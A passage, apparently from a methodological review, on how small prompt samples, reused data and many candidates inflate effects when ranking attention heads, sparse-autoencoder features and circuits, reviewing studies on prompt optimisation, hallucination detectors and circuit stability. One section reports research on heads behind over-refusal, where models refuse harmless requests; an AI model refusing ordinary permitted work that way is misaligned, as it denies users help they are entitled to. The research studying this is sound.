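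A model with 1,024 heads offers far fewer chances for such false positives. At a threshold of p < 0.001, about one irrelevant head should pass, and the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent if the heads are independent. The expected number of false positives grows if the researcher also tries several scores, spans of text and ways of averaging over tokens.

Correcting for the number of tests would have removed the false positives in the salmon study, but it makes the winner's curse worse for the heads that survive. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of tests, here 1,024. With ten prompts per group, this raises the smallest significant d from 0.94 to about 2.4, so a head with a true d of 0.8 could pass only if its observed d were at least about three times too large. With a hundred prompts per group, the corrected cutoff is about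 0.6, so the same head could pass even if its observed d equaled its true d.

Yarkoni argued in *Big Correlations in Little Studies* (2009), a comment on the correlation dispute, that this combination of small samples and strict thresholds was the main cause of the inflated values, rather than the reuse of data. In the survey, larger studies did report smaller correlations, and the pattern was about as strong in the independent analyses as in the circular ones. Vul and colleagues replied that small samples and reuse inflate the values together. This seems right, because removing either one reduces the inflation. Measuring the selected heads on new prompts removes the selection bias even with small groups, although the new estimates are noisy. Larger groups shrink the bias even if the researcher reuses the data.

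### Sample size and replication

Later work in neuroscience focused on sample size. Button and colleagues (2013) warned in *Power Failure* that small studies make findings unreliable, and Marek and colleagues (2022) argued that finding reproducible links between individual differences in brain and behaviour requires thousands of participants. Critics of the 2022 paper replied that multivariate methods, which combine many brain locations into one prediction, need fewer people. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which extends the salmon test to networks with random weights, cites both the Button and Marek papers when discussing the small samples of early brain imaging.

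The critics' reasoning applies to heads as well. If 20 heads each have a true d of 0.8 and their scores vary independently within each group, the average of all 20 scores has a d of about 3.6. Ten prompts per group would be plenty to detect that difference, but the researcher doesn't know which 20 heads to average. If she lets a linear classifier find the weights for all 1,024 heads, it can almost always separate her twenty prompts perfectly, however she labels them. Kriegeskorte and colleagues make the same point about 100 observations in 100 dimensions. The classifier's accuracy has to be measured on new prompts, and even high accuracy there would not show which individual heads matter. Combining heads therefore helps someone building a monitor more than someone making a claim about a particular head.

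The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated published psychology studies and found effects that were smaller on average than the original ones. Psychologists still disagree about how much of the drop came from selection. Selection alone can produce a large drop if the original studies had little power, because their significant results would then greatly exaggerate the effects.

Critics of the project pointed out that some replications used different populations or procedures, which could have changed the true effect. The average drop in effect size therefore doesn't show how much was due to these changes and how much to selection. Researchers who study attention heads can separate the two more easily by running the identical model on new prompts from the same source. If the average d of the selected heads falls sharply, selection is the likely reason. A further drop on prompts from another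 source would suggest that the effect depends on the kind of prompt.

### Prompts selected on sixteen items

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the inflation in a similar kind of selection, prompt optimisation, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the instruction it works from. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the program scored them on the same small set of items. Under the simplest rule, called greedy acceptance, the program kept the best version if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang also tested instructions on 600 items not used for selection. The tasks were classifying questions (TREC), classifying requests to a bank (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

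Hu and Tang fixed the hypotheses of their main study before running it. They used two Qwen2.5 models, with eight runs for each combination of model, task and condition. With 16 selection items, the final score on those items exceeded held-out accuracy by an average of 13 to 20 points, depending on the setting, compared with 1 to 5 points with 256 items. On Banking77, where the contrast was starkest, loops with 16 items raised the selection score by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy changed by −0.6 points (standard error 0.7).

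Newer models and published optimisation tools had the same problem. In one follow-up, Qwen3.5-4B started from an instruction that was already good. In another, the same model used GEPA, a tool that revises instructions by analysing failures. With 16 selection items, the average gains in percentage points were:

| Method and task | Gain on selection items | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a good instruction, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 |
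| Rewriting a good instruction, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With only 16 items, each is worth 6.25 points, so the reported gain on GSM8K is about one more correct answer. The first two rows come from only four runs each. Hu and Tang added four more runs after seeing the results, and they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory.

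A larger selection set reliably made the reported gains more accurate, but it didn't always produce better instructions. In the main study, going from 16 to 256 items raised the held-out gain on TREC from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K, the loops gained little with either set. With GEPA, the held-out gain did not grow detectably with the number of validation items. On a fixed budget, a small set allowed far more revisions, which may have made up for the worse choices.

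Hu and Tang also tested three stricter rules for accepting a new version. The first used McNemar's test, a significance test that counts only the items where the two instructions give different results. With 16 items, a new version needs a net gain of at least five items, or 31 points, to pass at the 5 percent level. The rule therefore rejected many real improvements, and its held-out gains on TREC were 7.4 and 12.3 points lower than those of greedy acceptance. The second rule chose the best version on half of the items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. It ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance (standard error 1.2). The third shrank the measured gains using the distribution of true gains in a pilot study, and ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (standard error 1.1).

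So none of the three rules improved the final instructions overall. Similarly, in simulations by Berman and colleagues, correcting the estimates didn't improve the choice of a winner. This suggests that researchers would still need to remeasure attention heads picked by a stricter rule.

Shrinkage did make the reported gains more accurate. Among versions from the same round, the winner's average estimated advantage was within 0.6 points of the held-out value with shrinkage and 5.0 points off without it. Over complete runs, shrinkage removed most of the average bias, but estimates in individual settings were still off by as much as 8.5 points. The remaining error was common to all the versions, so comparing them could not reveal it. Similarly, if an odd request raises every head's d, comparing the heads cannot reveal the error.

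The more reliable remedy was to score the first and latest instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as a loop with 16 items used, and removed the average bias. The typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, but 5.7 points is still as large as a typical gain. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

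### From voxels and instructions to attention heads

These experiments support the prediction that small samples and reusing data inflate selected effects, but their figures can't be converted into an expected error in d. A prompt-optimisation loop makes many successive decisions on the same items, so its errors can accumulate, whereas a researcher usually ranks heads once but from a much larger set of candidates.

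Attention heads are in some ways easier to study than brains. Repeated runs of a network on the same prompt give the same result, unlike repeated brain scans, so the uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of prompts, and researchers can often write or generate more of those with little effort. Checking a particular head is also simpler than checking a brain area, because head 24 in layer 17 is the same component on every prompt. Vul and colleagues note that neuroscientists must first decide how close two locations in different brains have to be to count as the same one. Researchers face a similar problem when they compare heads across different models.

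However, exact measurement makes circular analysis harder to detect. Vul and colleagues became suspicious because the published correlations were higher than noisy instruments should allow. Attention weights have no such ceiling, so a d of 3 might be real, and its size alone doesn't show that the analysis was circular. Head selection also lacks a safeguard that brain imaging has. Active voxels tend to be adjacent, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that requiring a connected region limits how closely the selection can fit the noise. Heads have no comparable spatial layout, so researchers usually pick them one at a time from anywhere in the model.

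Prompts also run short when the behaviour is rare. If a model complies with 2 percent of harmful requests, the researcher needs about 2,500 requests to find 50 that it complies with. She can run that many, but writing that many distinct requests is much harder. The 50 may also have something in common, such as a phrase that happens to get past the model's training, and would then count as fewer than 50 independent cases.

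## How interpretability papers have selected heads and features by group differences

Interpretability papers that select components by comparing two groups of prompts differ widely in how many prompts they use, how they rank components and whether they test the selected ones on other data. One paper ranks components by Cohen's d, as the researcher with 1,024 heads does, but uses a thousand texts per group instead of ten. Its selection still went wrong, even though its d values are precise.

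### Ranking features by Cohen's d

The components in that paper are features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained on a language model's internal vectors. The autoencoder rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and its strength in a given vector is its activation, which is usually zero. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as programming code or arithmetic. Researchers often look for the features behind a particular behaviour by comparing activations on two groups of texts, much as they do with head scores.

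Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, looked for features that represent reasoning. They took 1,000 texts with written-out reasoning, such as solutions to hard mathematics problems, and 1,000 ordinary texts, mostly from the web. They cut each text to 64 tokens and recorded every feature's highest activation in it. Then they computed d for every feature (16,384 in most models) and kept the 100 with the largest values. In the 14 main combinations of model, layer and reasoning corpus, the average d of these 100 features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043.

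With 1,000 texts per group, the standard error of d is about 0.05, a tenth of the standard error in the researcher's data. Ma and colleagues report d only for the texts they used in the ranking, so selection must have inflated the values, but the inflation is small and the selected features do distinguish the two kinds of text. Even if the 100 selected features were the ones whose errors raised d the most, chance would have added only about 0.13 to their average d, or 0.15 in the largest dictionary, which has 65,536 features.

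### Reasoning and the words that accompany it

Texts with written-out reasoning also differ from ordinary texts in wording. They often contain phrases such as "wait" and "I need to figure out". A feature that responds only to these phrases could have a large d without representing any reasoning.

To test for this, Ma and colleagues identified the tokens on which each feature was most active and inserted a few of them into ordinary texts, typically three in a text of 64 tokens. For each of eight ways of inserting them, they compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones, then classified the feature by the largest of the eight d values. Using Cohen's cutoffs, they called a feature token-driven if d was at least 0.8, partially token-driven if it was at least 0.5, and weakly token-driven if it was at least 0.2, provided the difference was also statistically significant. Between 45 and 90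 percent of the selected features fell into one of these classes. Two runs on older models, reported in an appendix, gave 43 percent.

Taking the strongest of eight effects favours large values, but this matters little with groups of this size, because a feature that none of the insertions affected would reach 0.2 by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Using Cohen's labels is a bigger problem. At a d of 0.2, an altered text scores higher than an unaltered one only about 56 percent of the time, if the scores are roughly normal, so saying that the tokens activate such a feature overstates the effect. The share is still large, at 23 to 66 percent, when only features with a d of at least 0.8 are counted.

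In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the inserted tokens raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the features' average of 558 on reasoning texts. The paper describes this as parity, but the average depends mostly on a few very active features. The median rose from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning texts, so the tokens closed about a third of the gap. This layer had the fewest token-driven features of the 14 combinations, and the tokens may have had a larger effect in the others.

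Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that the tokens had not activated. By their criteria, a genuine reasoning feature has to respond reliably to reasoning, ignore ordinary texts that merely contain its typical phrases, and keep responding when someone rewords the reasoning. They had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for ordinary texts that activated each feature and paraphrases of reasoning texts that didn't. None of the 248 features met the criteria. One seemed to respond to planning the steps of an answer, but it responded just as readily to directions for tourists going to a temple, which also explained what they had to do before they could do something else.

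This result doesn't rule out reasoning features in language models. Gemini could write up to 50 candidates of each kind for a feature, and the search stopped once three of each had worked. Ma and colleagues did not run the same search on a feature of known meaning, so it is unclear how often a genuine one would survive. Some paraphrases also only summarised a solution that the original had worked through in the first person, so they may have removed the reasoning along with the phrases. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by this kind of comparison. They leave open the possibility that some features respond to both phrases and reasoning, or that reasoning is spread over many features.

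A different ranking statistic would not have helped, because the two groups of texts differed in wording as well as in reasoning. For one model layer, Ma and colleagues also ranked the features by the probability of superiority and by how much more often they were active on reasoning texts. In these rankings, 95 and 96 of the top 100 features, respectively, were token-driven to some degree, compared with 90 in the ranking by d.

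The paper also offers a reason why sparse autoencoders might favour cue words. In its simplified model, the internal vector for a reasoning text is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where v₁ is the direction of a cue word and g is a random vector spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, which stands for the many ways of expressing the same reasoning. Training penalises active features with a strength λ. In effect, this moves every coordinate toward zero by λ/2 and removes those that were smaller than that to begin with. Suppose a and b are both 1, λ is 0.2 and there are 400 other directions. The cue shrinks only from 1 to 0.9. But the typical coordinate of g is about 0.05, so most of them vanish, and only about 1 percent of g's squared length survives.

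This explains how a single cue could outlast a richer signal. However, Ma and colleagues base the model on the assumption that reasoning has no stable direction of its own, which is much of what a researcher would want to find out. They present the model as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how real autoencoders train.

In a small final experiment, they amplified each of the top three features in one model and measured its accuracy on two difficult benchmarks. Accuracy never improved. The abstract calls the changes minimal, but amplifying one feature lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 37.9 to 13.6 percent. That drop may only mean the amplification was too strong.

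### Thirty pairs of questions

Matched prompts can remove many differences in wording, but the two prompts in a pair must still differ somehow, and a head's score may reflect that difference instead of the behaviour of interest. In *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that cause over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. They had GPT-4o write 30 pairs of questions that differ only in the noun, such as how to kill a process and how to kill someone. For every head, they measured the attention from the last token to the noun, subtracted the harmful question's value from the harmless one's, and averaged over the pairs. They kept the heads with the largest averages: 64 of 1,024 in Llama 3 8B, 64 of 784 in Qwen2.5 7B, and 32 of 336 in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

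Wang and colleagues ranked the heads by the raw difference rather than by d, which favored heads with highly variable attention. The score also measures a difference between nouns, not between refusals. In the published examples, the harmless nouns are things such as processes and files, while the harmful ones always refer to people. A head that attends more to technical terms than to words like "someone" would score high even if it had nothing to do with refusing. The same few words for people recur in these examples, so the 30 pairs probably amount to fewer than 30 independent cases.

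The heads did affect refusals on other prompts. Wang and colleagues rescaled the output of the selected heads when a model seemed about to refuse. In one comparison, this reduced unnecessary refusals from 52 to 13 percent, while the safety rate, the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely, fell from 99 to 88 percent. Rescaling the next 64 heads in the ranking, at a strength that left the safety rate at 87 percent, reduced unnecessary refusals only to 27 percent. The ranking therefore contained useful information. But rescaling the lower-ranked heads still removed almost half of the unnecessary refusals, which makes it harder to argue that a small group of heads causes them.

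Wang and colleagues chose the number of heads, the strength of the rescaling and two other settings using a separate set of 90 prompts. Sixty came from OR-Bench and AdvBench, which they also used for testing. They describe the 90 prompts as independent of the tests but don't say whether they excluded them from the test sets. Any overlap could explain only a little of the improvement, because it would involve at most 30 of the 1,319 OR-Bench test prompts and 30 of the 520 from AdvBench.

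In a further experiment in the appendix, Wang and colleagues selected heads from 2, 20, 40 and 60 examples and compared the results on the test benchmarks. The heads chosen from two examples did best, and performance declined as the number grew. They attribute the decline to noise from the more varied attention patterns that more examples bring. But averaging over more examples normally reduces random error. Perhaps the two examples happened to suit the benchmarks, or perhaps the score doesn't measure what makes a head useful. Either way, a researcher who uses benchmark results to choose the number of examples can no longer use those benchmarks as an independent test of the heads.

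### Attention that looks specialised

A simple change to the prompts can sometimes reveal what a head responds to. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) searched for heads that help a model work out the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In Pythia 14M, a very small model with 24 heads, one head put on average 0.76 of the ambiguous word's attention on the adjective. This was 3.7 standard deviations above the average head. When they changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mainly to the word directly before "lamb". It had mostly been attending to the previous token, which was always the adjective in the original sentences. A second head in the same layer continued to attend to the adjective.

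For Pythia 410M, which has 384 heads, Rivière and Trott combined five measures into one index by converting each to a z-score (the head's distance from the average head in standard deviations) and averaging them. The measures included the head's attention to the informative word in several kinds of altered sentence, and how closely that attention rose with the model's performance during training.

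A z-score looks like Cohen's d but divides by the spread between heads instead of the spread between prompts. It can show that a head is unusual compared with the others, but not whether its score would be similar on new prompts. Some head would have the highest index even with only two sentences. Rivière and Trott used hundreds of sentences, and requiring high attention across several types of sentence made a high index less likely to occur by chance.

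They then switched off the attention patterns of the six heads with the highest index and, as a control, those of six lower-scoring heads in the same layers. They judged the model by how well its internal vectors predicted people's ratings of whether two uses of a word have related meanings. At its best layer, the intact model explained 52 percent of the variance in these ratings. Averaged over layers and stages of training, switching off the selected heads reduced the explained variance by only about 0.1 percentage points more than switching off the controls. There was no reliable difference at the best layer.

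The ablation used the original sentences, which had also contributed to the index. This reuse would probably have made the selected heads look more important, so it can't explain the tiny effect in the larger model. Rivière and Trott suggest that other heads in that model perform the same function. Attention to the informative word, however consistent, may also contribute little to the larger model's representation of the ambiguous one. In the 14-million-parameter model, removing the two candidate heads reduced the variance explained by about 3 percentage points more than removing controls did, a substantial loss for a model that explained only 15 percent.

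### Testing selected heads on other texts

In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested their selection of heads, unchanged, on two further sets of texts. They studied how language models process short Dutch stories that don't quite make sense. In one version of a story, Megan eats a pear but not an apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. In another, the story mentions only pears before the final apple. Both are incoherent, but the first seems less so to human readers because it mentions an apple earlier. The models also gave the final word a higher probability in the first version.

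The first experiment had 36 sets of four such stories. For each head in a medium-sized Dutch GPT-2 model, Takmaz and colleagues calculated the entropy of its attention at the word "again", which is higher when the head spreads its attention more widely. They ranked the heads by the absolute difference in average entropy between the two incoherent versions, without dividing by a standard deviation, and switched off the top 5, 10, 25 or 100.

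They first measured the effect on the same stories. With the top 25 heads turned off, the model's surprise at the final word stayed the same in the version that mentioned only pears and changed in the other three. They selected heads by entropy but measured surprise, so reusing the stories does not automatically make the analysis circular. Chance errors in the selection would bias the result only if the two quantities tend to vary together across stories, which is plausible but not certain.

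Takmaz and colleagues then switched off the same heads in two other experiments. The pattern was similar in a second study of "again", which used 36 new sets of stories. In a study of "too", surprise changed in all versions, including the one that had been unaffected before. They conclude that the heads share a mechanism for tracking coherence, but that it may work differently for different words. The second "again" study supports this better than the "too" study does. Removing 25 heads can disturb a model's predictions for many reasons, so a change in every version is little evidence that the heads track coherence in particular.

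*AggTruth* (2025), by Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, shows more clearly how much a test on other data can matter. They built a detector for hallucinations, meaning statements that the source text given to the model doesn't support. The detector uses each head's attention to that text, and the four models they studied have between 672 and 1,024 heads. One of their selection rules compares groups by dividing a head's median score on hallucinated passages by its median on correct ones, then keeps the heads with the highest and lowest ratios. Another keeps the heads whose scores correlate most strongly with the labels, if p is below 0.001.

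Matys and colleagues trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on three others, measuring accuracy by AUROC, which equals the probability of superiority. For Llama 2, a detector that sums each head's attention to the source scored 0.885 in cross-validation on summaries of news articles. It scored 0.706 on a different set of summaries, and 0.724 and 0.660 on two sets of questions and answers. Guessing scores 0.5, so the detector lost more than 40 percent of its apparent advantage over guessing on each new dataset.

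Some of this drop probably reflects real differences between the datasets, but the way Matys and colleagues divided the responses may also have contributed. They used overlapping chunks of eight tokens, so neighbouring chunks share seven. If neighbours land on different sides of a cross-validation split, the detector is tested on text nearly identical to text it was trained on. The overlap also makes the p < 0.001 requirement less strict than it looks, because the calculation treats thousands of overlapping chunks as independent.

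### Cohen's d with small groups

None of these papers ranks attention heads by Cohen's d on a small group of prompts. Ma and colleagues used d for features, with large groups. Wang and colleagues compared small groups of prompts by the raw difference between them. The paper on attention mean fields discussed earlier uses a similar statistic, Hedges' g, to compare classes of prompts.

A handful of papers can't show how common the combination is. It may also be hard to find in print, because a researcher can use d while exploring a model and report only the heads she chose. To estimate how common it is, someone would have to survey interpretability papers, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues did for brain-imaging studies, and check which prompts each paper used to select its heads and which it used to measure them.

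## Experiments that repeat the selection on new prompts or with another analysis

A researcher can test a shortlist of heads by repeating the selection with new prompts or different analysis settings and counting how many heads appear on both lists. Most published tests of this kind concern circuits. A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour. The components are attention heads and MLP blocks, which process each token position separately. The connections, called edges, carry the output of one component to a later one. GPT-2 small, a common test model, has 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks and, by one count, 32,491 edges.

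### Measuring overlap

The usual measure of agreement between two selections A and B is the Jaccard index, the number of items in both divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two lists of 20 heads with 10 in common contain 30 different heads, so their Jaccard index J is 0.33, even though they share half their entries. Two lists of equal length with a J of 0.8 share 89 percent of their entries. If the lengths differ, J can't reach 1. A list of 10 and a list of 28 score at most 10/28, or 0.36, which happens when the longer list contains all of the shorter one.

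Noise lowers the index quickly. In the earlier example, 20 of the model's heads have a true d of 0.8 and the other 1,004 have a true d of zero. If two researchers each rank the heads by |d| using their own ten prompts per group, their top 20s will share about one head, for a J of about 0.03. With fifty prompts per group, they would share about 14, for a J of 0.54.

### Circuits from resampled prompts

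*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measures how much circuits change when the prompts change. It covers GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three standard tasks: naming the person who receives something in a short story (indirect object identification), choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject, and completing a span of years with a later year.

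To find a circuit, researchers first score every edge on every prompt. They run the model normally, run it again with the edge's signal replaced by its signal from a corrupted version of the prompt, and record the change in the output. Doing this for every edge takes a lot of compute, so they usually use edge attribution patching, which estimates the changes from gradients, a measure of how sensitive the output is to small changes inside the model. They then average each edge's scores over the prompts and keep the edges with the largest averages.

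Méloux and colleagues created 100 datasets by drawing prompts with replacement from the original set and ran the whole procedure on each. They also tried new datasets of the same kind and reworded prompts. Circuit error in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model:

| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
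| Prompts resampled with replacement | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Reworded prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

They interpret the higher overlap in the last two rows to mean that the general mechanism is more robust to a change of prompts than to sampling noise. This is hard to accept, because a new dataset brings sampling noise of its own. If the datasets were equally large, circuits found on new datasets should differ at least as much as circuits found on resampled data. Some other difference between the experiments, such as dataset size, probably contributed. The average for reworded prompts also leaves out the verb task. The 0.56 is therefore a poor guide to how much overlap a new study would find.

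When Méloux and colleagues computed the effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a single edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. Each effect is a difference between two runs on the same prompt, so this corresponds to a paired d of about 2. The standard error would be 16 percent of the effect when averaging over ten prompts and 5 percent when averaging over a hundred. With the gradient shortcut, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, which at least doubles these errors. A modest number of prompts is therefore enough to measure many exact effects, and the circuits probably change mostly because many edges lie close to the cutoff.

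Changing the analysis settings made a larger difference than changing the prompts. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits from seven combinations of settings with the most typical of the seven. The lowest Jaccard index was 0.071, on the task of naming the recipient, where the two circuits had nine and six edges and shared one. But all seven circuits for that task gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69 percent of prompts, and we shouldn't expect analyses to agree when none of them finds a working circuit. The result for completing years is more troubling, because a circuit of 10 edges and one of 28 shared only three edges although each matched the full model on about 80 percent of prompts.

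Méloux and colleagues recommend that papers report the average Jaccard index over at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest that a circuit should score at least 0.8 to be called stable. Reporting the index seems more useful than applying the cutoff, because the index gives an edge that barely passed selection the same weight as one that accounts for most of the effect. They acknowledge that a measure weighted by importance might show that a circuit's most important edges stay the same across resamples while the others change.

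### Different circuits that do the same work

Low overlap doesn't necessarily mean either selection is wrong, since a network may have several routes to the same answer. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten more words and then the first five again, and has to predict the sixth. They sorted words into four bands by how often each occurs in the model's training data, and built prompts from each band and from a mixture of all four. For each condition, they drew three fresh sets of prompts and ran the ACDC algorithm on each, which removes an edge if replacing its signal hardly changes the output. They did this for five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and got 75 circuits.

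Each circuit came from 1,050 prompts, yet two circuits from the same word-frequency band often differed considerably. Their average Jaccard index was 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest, compared with 0.763 and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. Word frequency therefore had a small effect, statistically distinguishable from zero in all five models, but repeating the search within a band produced much larger differences. A researcher who extracted only one circuit per band could easily have mistaken those differences for separate mechanisms for common and rare words.

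Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the edges that differed between conditions had different functions. They started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added those found for only one. The added edges improved accuracy in the other conditions by 81 to 97 percent as much as in the condition they came from. Only 1 to 2 percent of these condition-specific edges were stable across the three draws. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' accuracy. The researchers conclude that the search picks one of many subsets that perform the same computation.

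A positive control supports this interpretation. The team trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised pair. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The same circuit-finding procedure found circuits for the rules that differed in structure and function, so it can detect separate mechanisms when they exist.

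However, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands reached 92.1 percent accuracy on higher-frequency words, but circuits from the higher bands reached only 71.7 percent on lower-frequency ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, because the low-frequency circuits had more edges. That is plausible, since the added edges helped all conditions about evenly. The asymmetry did not carry over to a second task.

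The circuits may also differ less in their heads than in their edges, because two circuits can contain the same head but keep different connections to it. Depending on the model, the edges found in all five conditions made up 15 to 66 percent of all the edges found, but they connected 48 to 91 percent of the components in the circuits.

### Circuits from different analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would give the same account of one model's behaviour. They should if a company is to use the account in documents that the EU AI Act requires. Using GPT-2 small and the task of naming the recipient, Mahale varied seven choices: the search method, the way of replacing a removed signal, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed that picks the prompts. Every option came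 from published code or papers, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run.

Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers the behaviour mostly depends on and how many components it involves. Half of all pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04 or less, and 73.2 percent of all pairs had different statements. The most common statement, from 41 percent of the combinations, described a large circuit concentrated in the early layers, and the next most common, from 28 percent, described a small circuit concentrated in the late layers.

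Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, the share of conflicting pairs fell to 27.1 percent. This figure somewhat understates the disagreement, because it includes 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 edges that all led to the same statement. At each size up to 2,000 edges, the original statements still conflicted in 34 to 58 percent of pairs. The circuits did carry some information, since with 10 edges the statements conflicted in 45 percent of pairs, compared with 73 percent for randomly chosen edges.

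The choice of prompts barely affected the statements. Fixing the seed reduced the share of conflicting pairs by only 0.1 percentage points, while fixing the evaluation metric reduced it by 14. Collecting more prompts therefore can't be expected to make two analysts agree if they use different metrics. The 73.2 percent also doesn't estimate how often real analysts would disagree, because the study gives every combination equal weight, although researchers surely prefer some to others, and because the size rule discarded more than half of the combinations, so unevenly that one of the four metrics supplied 52 percent of the circuits.

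Mahale also argues that these circuits are not different versions of one mechanism, as in the copying task. The evidence is a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, which means that two circuits succeeded or failed on the same prompts hardly more often than their accuracy alone would produce. This doesn't establish that the accurate circuits work differently. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and accuracy at the smallest sizes was about 51 percent. Circuits that can't do the task will naturally fail on different prompts. Circuits that are right 95 percent of the time would succeed together on about 90 percent of prompts even if their errors were unrelated, so a low kappa reflects only their rare mistakes.

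The two studies are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method with one threshold per model in their main analysis, while Mahale varied nearly everything. Circuits may be equivalent across repeated runs of one method but not across different methods.

### Differences between heads that replicate

The best evidence that a ranking of heads can be reproduced comes from models that process both images and text. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, studied hallucinations, meaning words that the image doesn't support. They had two models describe 500 photographs and answer 9,000 yes-or-no questions about them. For each head, they recorded how its attention was divided among the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the words the model had already produced.

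They matched hallucinated words with correct ones at similar positions, took the difference in each head's attention, and divided the average difference by its standard error. For independent pairs, this is the paired d multiplied by the square root of the number of pairs, so both rank heads in the same order. They then split the data in two and compared the pattern across heads between the halves. The cosine similarity, which is 1 if two patterns are proportional and around 0 if they are unrelated, ranged from 0.757 to 0.996 across the four combinations of model and task.

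The strongest heads also remained stronger than average. The top 10 percent of heads in one half accounted for 21 to 33 percent of the squared deviation in the other half, compared with 10 to 12 percent when Wang and colleagues randomly flipped the signs of the differences. This measure addresses a weakness of the cosine, which can be high just because all heads shift in the same direction. Still, the other 90 percent of heads accounted for at least two thirds of the squared deviation, so these results don't support the claim that the signal is concentrated in a few heads.

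The samples were also much larger than twenty prompts. If the errors in the two halves are independent, the cosine roughly equals the reliability of a list made from half the data, in the sense used earlier for noisy rankings. With one twenty-fifth of that data, the reliability would fall from 0.996 to about 0.91 in the best case and from 0.757 to about 0.11 in the worst. A small study could therefore succeed or fail depending on the model and task, and the researcher would not know beforehand which.

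Each head's average division of attention on correct words was far more stable, with a correlation of at least 0.9999 between halves. That correlation doesn't show that the measurements are precise enough to rank heads, because the ranking depends on differences between two groups, which were much noisier than the averages. A reproducible difference may also have a cause other than the one of interest. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on individual heads, and they say they can't tell whether the deviations cause hallucinations, follow from them or reflect the model's attempt to correct them.

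### When the choice of head hardly matters

If many heads carry the same information, a detector can work well even though the ranking behind it is arbitrary. In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a detector that predicts whether a statement or an upcoming answer is false. It picks the head in each layer whose output best separates true from false examples in the training data, then averages their scores over all layers. Replacing the best head in each layer with a random one changed the AUROC by less than 0.7 percentage points in all nine settings tested. The random version still used one head from every layer, so the result doesn't show that any single head would be enough.

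The same paper shows that the choice of the best layer can be unstable. Guo and colleagues selected the most informative layer in each of five training sets, any two of which shared three quarters of their examples. The same layer was selected all five times in only 4 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, and in one combination a different layer was selected each time. Averaging over all layers gave the detector a higher AUROC than using the selected layer in all 18 combinations, by 0.55 to 5.15 points.

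In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, Van Dijk (2026) measured how far each head's attention departs from an even spread over the text and trained a probe to predict from these values whether an answer was correct. The probe used a penalty that sets most heads' weights to zero, so it also selected heads. No head was selected on all four question sets, and none was shared by all three model families.

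The comparison between families is uninformative because van Dijk matched heads by layer and number. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the fifth head in one model has no particular relation to the fifth head in another. The comparison between question sets is fairer because it concerns the same heads. But this kind of penalty tends to keep one of several similar heads and drop the others, and a small change in the data can change which one it keeps.

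On one of the question sets, van Dijk also removed the 50 most heavily weighted heads from the probe's inputs. The AUROC rose slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872, so the remaining heads evidently contained the same information. This helps anyone building a monitor, but it contradicts any claim that the model's uncertainty is represented specifically in the top-ranked heads.

### Whether a successful ablation settles the matter

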